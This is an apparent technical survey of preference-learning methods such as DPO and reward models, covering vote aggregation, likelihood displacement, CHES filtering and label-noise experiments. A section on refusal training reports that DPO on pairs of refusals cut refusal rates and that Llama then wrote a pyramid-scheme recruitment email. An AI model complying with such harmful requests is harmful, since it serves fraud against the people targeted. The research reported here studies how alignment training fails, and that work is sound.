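A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but the reward model ranks B first because B has the highest total. B's total is higher because everyone prefers it to C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without C in the data, A would rank first. B's fitted score is about 0.31 above A's, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Randomly flipping labels would move every share in the table towards one half by the same proportion, so it would not change this order.

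This can make the model worse overall, even when the labels are honest and unlimited and the method works as its mathematics implies. Suppose the starting model writes A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and the developer applies the fitted scores at β = 0.1. The odds of B against A rise about 21-fold, and the trained model writes B 68% of the time. If the same annotators then compare the two models, they prefer the trained one only 45% of the time.

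But B may be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. If people lose as much satisfaction going from their first choice to their second as from their second to their third, B gives more satisfaction on average than A. Training then raises average satisfaction even though it lowers the win rate. A developer with one model for millions of users could reasonably want a compromise that nobody ranks last.

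Labels don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, so they can't show which answer is best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose advice they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

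Borda count can also go wrong in the other direction, by favouring an answer that hardly anyone wants much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all readers give medium-length summaries a reward of 1. A third of readers give long summaries 4, another third give short ones 4, and all other rewards are 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons, so DPO ranks them first. Still, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

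If people's departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions pooled labels still rank the answers by average reward. So disagreement that is spread evenly over the answers does little damage, much like label noise.

### The choice of pairs and the incentive to lie

Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to DPO and to pairs that aren't equally common. Each opponent then counts in proportion to how often the developer samples it. In the 60–40 example, with A and B equally common, B ranks first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. If the developer had sampled from her own starting model, C would have been too rare to change the order, and A would still have ranked first.

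Small changes in sampling can change which answer DPO ranks higher. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the dependence on sampling remains even with unlimited data.

Borda count also rewards strategic lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the 60–40 example, the people who prefer A could claim to like C better than B. B's total would then fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Paid annotators may not bother to lie like this, but users who give feedback on a product they care about might.

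The hidden context can also be the labelling criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. They tested whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
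|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the helpfulness pairs to the harmlessness pairs made the reward model much worse at resisting jailbreaks but much better at judging helpfulness, so whether the added pairs have negative marginal value depends on which ability is tested.

The remedy in the paper, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, one version rated the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of the prompts and was still 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. They tested only reward models here, and didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

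### Cycles and longer lists

In Ana, Ben and Chloe's cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the fitted scores are equal if all three pairs are equally common, so DPO leaves the model unchanged.

Uneven sampling makes this worse. If annotators compare A with B far more often than the other pairs, the fit ranks the answers A, C, B. If they mostly compare B with C, it ranks them B, A, C. The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases, so the order depends entirely on the developer's choice of pairs. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) delete majority preferences until no cycle remains, but keep every unanimous preference. This method at least makes it explicit which majority preferences are overridden.

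A different problem appears when annotators choose a favourite from a longer list. The usual loss for lists assumes that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^score. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to an assumption behind this formula, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding a third option never changes the odds between the other two.

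To adapt one of their examples, suppose a chatbot guesses people's favourite pet, and 60% of people like cats best. If the options are "dog" and "cat", 60% choose "cat". When "feline" is added, the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so "dog" wins with 40% against 30% for each. The fitted score of "dog" is then 0.29 higher than that of "cat", so a model that maximises the score guesses "dog".

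Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a prompt about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers, GPT-4 wrote more informative ones, and a simulated annotator chose GPT-4's about 70% of the time. When trained on queries with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each training query had one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy on the same kind of test pairs fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

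Developers can avoid this by breaking each list into pairs, as OpenAI did with the rankings for InstructGPT. Xu and colleagues think this could be more robust but may have flaws of its own. Pairs aren't enough for some losses, such as SLiC, with which the trained model gives a less popular answer more often as the number of ways to phrase it grows. The paper suggests this would favour long answers, because they can be worded in so many ways.

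### Unanimous preferences and average satisfaction

Voting theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model scores it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the reward model produces it.

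The 60–40 example violates the second axiom because the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the fitted reward model ranks B first. The example satisfies the first axiom because everyone prefers B to C, and the model scores B above C. The first axiom always holds when the model can score each answer independently and every pair is compared equally often.

Ge and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Bradley–Terry training then violates both axioms on some datasets, as does training with any loss from a broad class of convex functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how the proof works. If two answers have almost identical features and everyone prefers the first, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, because their scores are nearly equal either way. The feature weights depend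 instead on comparisons where the voters disagree, and these weights can give the unanimous favourite a slightly lower score than the other answer.

The violation in that proof concerns a tiny difference in score, and developers usually train a reward model's features along with its last layer, so it isn't clear how much the violation matters in practice. Richer models don't fully solve the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues report a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) that scores built from polynomials of limited degree still violate both axioms. Balanced sampling helps more. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, the scores satisfy Pareto optimality but still violate majority consistency.

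Ge and colleagues construct another rule that satisfies both axioms, provided that a weighted sum of the features can express each voter's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that condition by letting individual answers deviate from the weighted sum. The deviations don't carry over to new answers, so Nasipuri and colleagues also train a plain weighted sum to break the axioms as rarely as possible. On a real dataset with labels from identified annotators, this plain weighted sum had 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training produced.

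In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much people lose, which axioms don't measure. They use a ratio called distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method delivers. Each user's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number s sets how reliably they pick the answer they like more.

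If each user gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least roughly s/2, even with unlimited users. For people who pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the exact bound is 2.34. Two-stage training without a penalty can have higher distortion than that, but never above 5.5 at this value of s. With the penalty, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially in s, and it has no limit if the developer may sample the two answers of a pair jointly. In this analysis, DPO gives the same result as two-stage training.

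The exponential case needs three answers. Almost everyone loves C, rates A at only 0.1 and gets nothing from B, while 2 people in 10,000 want only B. With s = 10, B wins 0.0245% of its comparisons against C, and A wins 0.0223%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model therefore scores B above A. Now suppose the starting model splits its answers evenly between A and B and writes C so rarely that the penalty keeps C rare during training. Training then moves nearly all the probability to B, and average satisfaction falls from about 0.05 to 0.0002.

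That is severe net harm from honest labels, but the setup is extreme because C must appear more than 20,000 times as often in the comparisons as A or B. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, always stays within the 2.34 bound for such users. It looks for the model that does best head-to-head against any rival equally close to the starting model, instead of fitting scores. They do not determine how badly two-stage training can do when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is more usual.

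## Near-identical answers and the falling probability of the preferred one

Suppose every annotator correctly labels "No" as a better answer to some question than "Never". Training on these labels can still make "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### How both answers can lose probability

A language model's embedding of a prompt, also called the hidden state, is a list of numbers. The model stores another list, called an output vector, for every word it can write. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) To score a word, the model multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The word's probability is proportional to e^score.

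Take a model that knows only three words, with these output vectors:

No (−1, 1), Never (−1.5, 1), Yes (1, 1)

The first number roughly stands for how affirmative a word is. The second is the same for all three words, so it can't affect the choice between them. When No is labeled as better than Never, DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is (−1, 1) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, 0). A move of this size lowers No's score by 0.5 and Never's by 0.75, and raises Yes's by 0.5. No gains 0.25 on Never, as intended, but loses 1 relative to Yes.

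"No" and "Never" are both denials, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels most of what they share. The remaining difference is that "No" is milder, and this difference points towards "Yes".

If the hidden state starts at (−1, 0), the model nearly always answers in the negative. Repeating the same move gives:

| Moves | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 59% | 5% |
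| 1 | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 22% | 17% | 60% |
| 4 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

Each move raises the odds of "No" relative to "Never" by 28%, so the DPO loss keeps falling. Meanwhile, the probability of a negative answer drops from 95% to 18%.

This example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training changes them too, which helps the preferred word. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which coined the term "likelihood displacement", proves that if only the output vectors could change, training on a single pair of one-word answers would never lower the preferred answer's probability. The paper uses this result to argue against an earlier explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the dispreferred answer's probability shifts probability to whatever was already most likely. That effect exists, but in this setting the upward push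 on the preferred answer outweighs it, so the movement of the hidden state must be part of the explanation.

The same reasoning extends to whole answers and to all of a model's weights. Write g₊ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and g₋ for the dispreferred answer's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

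preferred: C × (squared length of g₊ − g₊·g₋)

dispreferred: C × (g₊·g₋ − squared length of g₋)

C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the pair's current weight. The product g₊·g₋ measures how much the two directions overlap. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because each answer's change depends on the other answer's gradient. Some invented numbers show the three possible outcomes, in units of C:

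| Squared length of g₊ | Squared length of g₋ | Overlap | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The gap between the answers grows in every row. When the overlap is small, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. When it is large, both rise if the preferred answer has the longer gradient, and both fall if the rejected answer does. In the three-word model, at the point where all the words are equally likely, the squared gradient lengths are 0.25 for No and 1 for Never and the overlap is 0.5, so both fall.

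Yuan and colleagues found that the dispreferred answer often has the larger gradient, so the probabilities of both answers commonly fall together. They also saw both probabilities rise in some runs on a summarisation dataset. This is a problem in safety training, where the dispreferred answer may be dangerous.

They also prove, in simplified settings, that the overlap grows as the two answers share more tokens. The overlap can be large for whole answers even when it is small or negative at individual tokens. They therefore propose, as one remedy, training only on selected tokens. When training Llama 3, Meta masked formatting tokens common to both answers.

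The link between shared wording and the preferred answer's falling probability goes back to *Smaug*, a February 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues. In controlled settings, they found that the preferred answer lost probability when a few edits could turn one answer into the other. Their remedy, DPOP, adds a penalty to ordinary DPO when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability.

### One prompt and one word

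Pal and others had attributed the fall to long answers, large datasets or models too small for the task. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment with none of these factors. They took statements from a dataset about personality traits, asked models whether they would say each one, and allowed only one-word answers. They first trained each model on such answers with SFT, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1. They did ten runs for each pair of words and discarded any in which the loss rose at some step.

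| Model | Label | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Opposite or doubtful words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

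When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred word went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes", an outcome Razin and colleagues call benign. When the words meant nearly the same thing, some of that probability went to words with a different meaning, which they call catastrophic.

Their theory matches the three-word model. The words that gain the most probability are those whose output vectors point the same way as the difference between the preferred and dispreferred words' vectors. That difference may be nearly at right angles to the preferred word's vector. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the difference has a component of length 0.16 along No's vector and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

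The falls in the table make the final models look worse than they were, though, because each is the largest drop between any two training steps and may start from a peak that training itself produced. The rise in words with the opposite meaning was also often brief. In OLMo-1B trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers, and "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" was 0.86 higher after 100 steps than at the start. The experiment confirms that the mechanism operates in real networks with a single correct label, but in these runs further training mostly moved the probability back to words with the right meaning.

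Other pairs in the dataset can make the preferred answer's probability fall further. For one-word answers, Razin and colleagues prove that a second pair tends to raise the preferred word's probability if that word is also the preferred answer in the second pair, and to lower it if the word is the rejected answer there. The effect is stronger when the hidden states of the two prompts are more alike. Contradictory labels on similar prompts therefore make displacement worse, although it can happen without them.

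### The CHES score

For longer answers, the fall also depends on the hidden states the model passes through as it processes each answer token by token. Let S₊ be the sum of these hidden states for the preferred answer and S₋ the sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = S₊·S₋ − squared length of S₊.

A higher score means more similar answers. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' expression for the preferred answer, but it reverses the sign and uses hidden states instead of gradients. In the exact theory, each product of two hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues approximate this by setting every coefficient to one, because they found that about 69% of them were positive.

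To test the score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's CHES score, the more displacement it showed, with no exceptions. The probability of the preferred answers fell severely in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest-scoring one. Edit distance, the measure *Smaug* had pointed to, didn't predict displacement in this test. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance, the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group.

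CHES also depends heavily on length. Almost all products of hidden states are positive in current models, so a long dispreferred answer adds many positive terms to S₊·S₋. In one of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B, about a fishtail braid, the preferred answer has 268 tokens and the dispreferred one has 564. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B contains a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token placeholder with no recipe. A length-normalised version divides each product by the lengths of its answers, which stops a filter from simply selecting pairs with long preferred answers.

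### Similar answers and close answers

Papers on preference data often call a pair "ambiguous", "hard" or "noisy" without saying whether its two answers look alike or are about equally good. These are different properties:

| | One answer is clearly better | The answers are about equally good |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" | "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" |
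| **Different wording** | A full recipe and an empty placeholder | Two sensible packing lists with different items |

The right-hand column holds low-margin pairs. Displacement depends instead on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Edit distance predicted displacement poorly. The Canberra pair has a correct label that more annotators would confirm, so cleaning the labels wouldn't remove the risk of displacement. The packing lists may have a meaningless label and still cause little displacement.

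### Training a model to refuse

The most serious case in Razin and colleagues' paper involves pairs of refusals. They wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Their prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, such as a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a small reward model called PairRM chose the preferred one.

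Both models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Llama's two answers to the pyramid scheme request were each a one-sentence refusal followed by an offer to help with something else.

One pass of DPO over about 370 prompts cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. After training, Llama wrote the pyramid-scheme email. The training did net harm to the behaviour that the pairs were meant to improve. Developers often accept some loss of safety in return for helpfulness, but nothing in this dataset rewarded helpfulness.

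Two refusals that sound identical are both similar and equally good, so the main result alone can't show which property caused the damage. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so PairRM's particular choices didn't cause it. The simple account of displacement doesn't easily explain the random-tie result, because the first-step effects of coin-flip labels cancel on average. The damage presumably builds up over later steps, or comes from the size of the steps, since Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate that kept training stable. That would fit the earlier argument that coin-flip labels do harm through curvature.

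Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. Displacement explains the first result better than the second, because some of the probability that leaves a preferred harmful answer could just as well have gone to refusals.

### Filtering, SFT terms and comparison oracles

A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, −λ log π(preferred), which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. Its effect on that log-probability is proportional to λ times the squared length of g₊ and is never negative, so a large enough λ stops the fall. The alternative is to remove the pairs that cause the fall. Razin and colleagues compared an SFT term with keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which is fewer than 20 pairs. They also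 tried "gold" pairs, each made up of a refusal and a harmful answer written by other models and labelled by people.

| Training | Change in the preferred answer's log-probability, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

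As a group, the pairs that the filter removed made the model worse when they were included in training. Most of them contained either two refusals or two harmful answers. The filter had to remove most of the data to help. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

The last row also shows that a fall in the preferred answer's probability isn't harmful in itself. Compared with the runs that ruined the models, the filtered runs lowered it almost as much for Gemma and more than half as much for Llama, but the probability went to different answers. When one answer is a refusal and the other complies, the difference between them points towards refusing, and other refusals can gain the probability that the preferred one loses.

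Discarding pairs wastes whatever information they hold. In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to use them without the DPO loss. They call a pair noisy if the starting model gives its two answers log-probabilities within 3 of each other, so neither is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. This is a third property, distinct from similarity and closeness in quality, because two very different answers can be equally likely. Their follow-up paper, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), states that "noisy" here doesn't imply a wrong label.

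ComPO first runs DPO on the pairs that are not noisy. It then makes a small random change to the model's output layer and checks, on a noisy pair, whether the preferred answer became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. A change that makes both answers less likely fails, even if it widens the gap between them. ComPO repeats this test 1,600 to 1,800 times per update. The update moves the weights towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed, and keeps only about the largest 1% of its entries.

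The next table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the win rates are corrected for answer length. All the pairs come from UltraFeedback.

| Model | Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 7.3% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 16.5% | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
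| Llama-3-8B Base | 3.2% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 24.1% | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Removing the noisy pairs changed the win rate by about a third of a point at most, down for the Mistral models and up for the Llama ones. By this measure, training on those pairs with ordinary DPO was wasted effort but showed no sign of net harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that their margin is a weaker way to find troublesome pairs than CHES, so the result doesn't rule out harm from the pairs that CHES would flag.

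The last column overstates ComPO's gains because it shows the best of five runs. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the five runs averaged 25.0%, less than one point above DPO on all pairs. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts with no length correction, the best run of the same model scored 10.5%, below both DPO (14.4%) and the starting model (10.9%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to ComPO's shorter answers, which averaged 468 compared with 513 for DPO.

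It is also unclear how much of ComPO's protection against displacement comes from the comparisons. ComPO changes only the output layer, and Razin and colleagues proved that, at least for one-word answers, DPO on a single pair can't lower the preferred answer's probability when only that layer changes. Running DPO on the output layer alone would help separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of this restriction.

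The 2026 follow-up adds newer models and uses the model's own fresh, unlabeled answers to set the size of each update. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 12.7% to 15.3% with DPO, 16.2% with the original ComPO, and 18.6% with the full online version. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it also improved, with the methods ranked in the same order. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares several remedies for displacement, including CHES filtering and an added likelihood term, and reports better results with its own method, MixDPO.

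### Why displacement is usually harmless

Displacement is very common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls on held-out test data too, so the effect isn't confined to the pairs a model trained on. If displacement usually ruined models, developers would have noticed quickly and DPO wouldn't have become so popular. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training with DPO on all pairs raised the length-corrected win rate of all seven starting models for which they report it.

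The probability of an exact wording is a poor guide to how a model behaves. One preferred answer that Chen and colleagues tracked in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a log-probability of about −46.8, or roughly 5 chances in 10²¹, so the model would almost never have written that exact text. If its probability falls a thousandfold while a hundred good paraphrases become more likely, users are no worse off.

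We should also expect the preferred answer's probability to fall somewhat when the model writes its own training answers. A model's answers have a higher average log-probability under that model than under any other, so any change to the model, good or bad, lowers the average. Informative labels can still raise the probability of the preferred answers, but only if their effect is larger than this general decline.

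The preferred answer is not always worth preserving, since it may only be the better of two mediocre attempts. A model that learns to produce something better than either has improved. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ideal behaviour is unclear when both answers come from a model still in training. They worry more about cases where the preferred answer is already excellent, such as a human-written solution or the output of a much stronger model.

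The danger is greatest when few answers are acceptable, or when the main alternative to the preferred kind of answer is a bad one. Razin and colleagues cite earlier papers in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Such problems have only a few correct answers, so almost any probability those answers lose goes to mistakes. A model can word a refusal in many acceptable ways, but when the preferred and dispreferred answers both refuse, training on the difference between them does little to favour refusing, and the lost probability can go to answers that comply.

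## Experiments that add wrong labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers add errors themselves. They first label a set of pairs using a judge, usually a large reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth. They then reverse a known share of the labels and train the same starting model once at each noise rate. Finally, they compare each trained model with the starting model on new prompts. A win rate below 50% means training made the model worse overall, and the drop from one noise rate to the next measures the harm from the extra errors.

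### The dose-response curve

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter reward model judged the outputs. The fine-tuned model wrote eight answers to every prompt, and these were randomly grouped into four pairs. They then trained on the pairs with DPO at β = 0.5 and noise rates from 5% to 50%, repeating the experiment with five to ten random seeds.

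The experiments added wrong labels in three ways. Random flips reverse labels regardless of the answers. "Stochastic" noise draws the judge's choice at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. The score gap is first divided by a temperature, so a higher temperature gives more errors. "Gaussian" noise adds a random amount to each answer's score before the comparison, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

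At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained models still beat the starting model at 45% noise but lost to it at 50%.

This pattern fits the theory of random flips, in which each additional percentage point of flipped labels removes a larger share of a dataset's remaining value as the flip rate approaches 50%. A large dataset can also lose much of its value before the model gets worse.

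The result at 50% noise matters most for the claim that noise only wastes computing time, because coin-flip labels appear to have done net harm. The win-rate formula weakens this evidence a little because it counts equal scores as losses. If the two models gave identical answers to 4% of the prompts and split the rest evenly, the win rate would be 48%, so a result just under 50% could come from a model that training had barely changed.

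The three kinds of noise did about the same damage at the same rate, even though stochastic noise puts its errors mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label should matter less. As its rate rises, stochastic noise becomes almost the same as random flipping. In the summarisation task, a 20% noise rate required a temperature of 0.9, which mislabels about 3% of pairs whose scores differ by 3 and 36% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.5. A 45% rate required a temperature of 8, which raises those figures to 41% and 48%. The kinds of noise do differ at low rates, but there every kind does so little damage that a difference would be hard to detect.

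Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by regularising more strongly. Raising β didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly made the models worse. Both measures presumably make it harder for the model to learn from the right labels as well as the wrong ones.

Filtering worked better, though not against random flips. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which the Bradley–Terry formula gave the higher-scoring answer at least an 80% chance of being preferred, which requires a score gap of about 1.4. This removed more than half of the data. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, the win rate still rose at every noise rate in both tasks, so the discarded pairs had been making the model worse. Random flips are equally common in close and distant pairs, so the filter left their rate unchanged. A threshold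 of 99% made results worse in all cases because too few pairs remained. The filter relied on the judge's own scores, which a developer with real data wouldn't have.

### Newer tests of random flips

In later experiments with larger models, flipped labels made models worse than clean labels did, but the size of the loss varied. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 17.1% for the starting model, 32.1% after training on the original labels, and 25.1% after training with 20% of the labels flipped, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain from training. For DPO on the same test, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a loss of 8.7% from the same share of flips, and losses of 2.9% to 5.4%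 for three other methods.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports a more gradual decline, with ten runs per setting. On Anthropic's comparisons, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% with the original labels to 81.8% with 20% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 40% flipped. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3% to 58.3% and then 55.5%. Neither dataset shows a sudden drop, but both series stop at 40%, where the steep part of Gao and colleagues' curve begins.

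In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) flipped up to 60% of the preference labels, so most were wrong at the highest rate. They used DPO to train Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback with labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The DPO-trained model won 43.8% of these comparisons without added noise, 36.2% with 30% of labels flipped and 27.0% with 60% flipped. Because the comparisons were with the dataset's answers, these figures don't show at which flip rate the model became worse than it was before training.

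In one case from the same paper, added noise seemed to help. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, phones expectant and new mothers with health advice, but its health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini to turn instructions such as "prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries" into a formula for allocating those calls. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the average score of DPO's formulas from 5,465 to 5,707, as measured by formulas that people had designed. But the allocations' win rate with an AI judge fell slightly, from 15.4% to 13.8%. Kim and colleagues point out that the "noiseless" labels were already unreliable, because they came from a language model judging a hard question. They suggest that the extra noise kept the model from fitting accidental patterns in those labels. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the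 gain could also be due to chance.

In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) found that adding wrong labels had hardly any effect. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten.

| Labels flipped | DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's labels | DPO on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.76 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 |
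| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 |

The starting model scored 6.75. Clean labels had raised the score by only 0.24 in one column and slightly lowered it in the other, so wrong labels had little to undo. The result therefore doesn't show that DPO can withstand having 75% of its labels flipped, and a score that doesn't change under that many flips probably doesn't measure what the labels teach.

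The steep part of the curve is clearer in reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained them from Llama-3.1-8B on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced a share of the labels with random levels. A random level favors the better answer about as often as the worse one, so replacing half of the labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping a quarter of them. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

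| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent share of flips | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

On RewardBench, each of the first three increases in label noise lowered the score by four or five points at most, and the last lowered it by 19. Scores within a single category varied more erratically. On reasoning questions, the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8%, higher than the 61.9% scored by the model that had half of its labels intact.

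The same experiment also tested a milder error that moved labels up or down by one level. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench score was 84.6%. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but never into the opposite preference. Mistakes about how much better an answer is seem to matter far less than mistakes about which answer is better.

### Errors that depend on the pair

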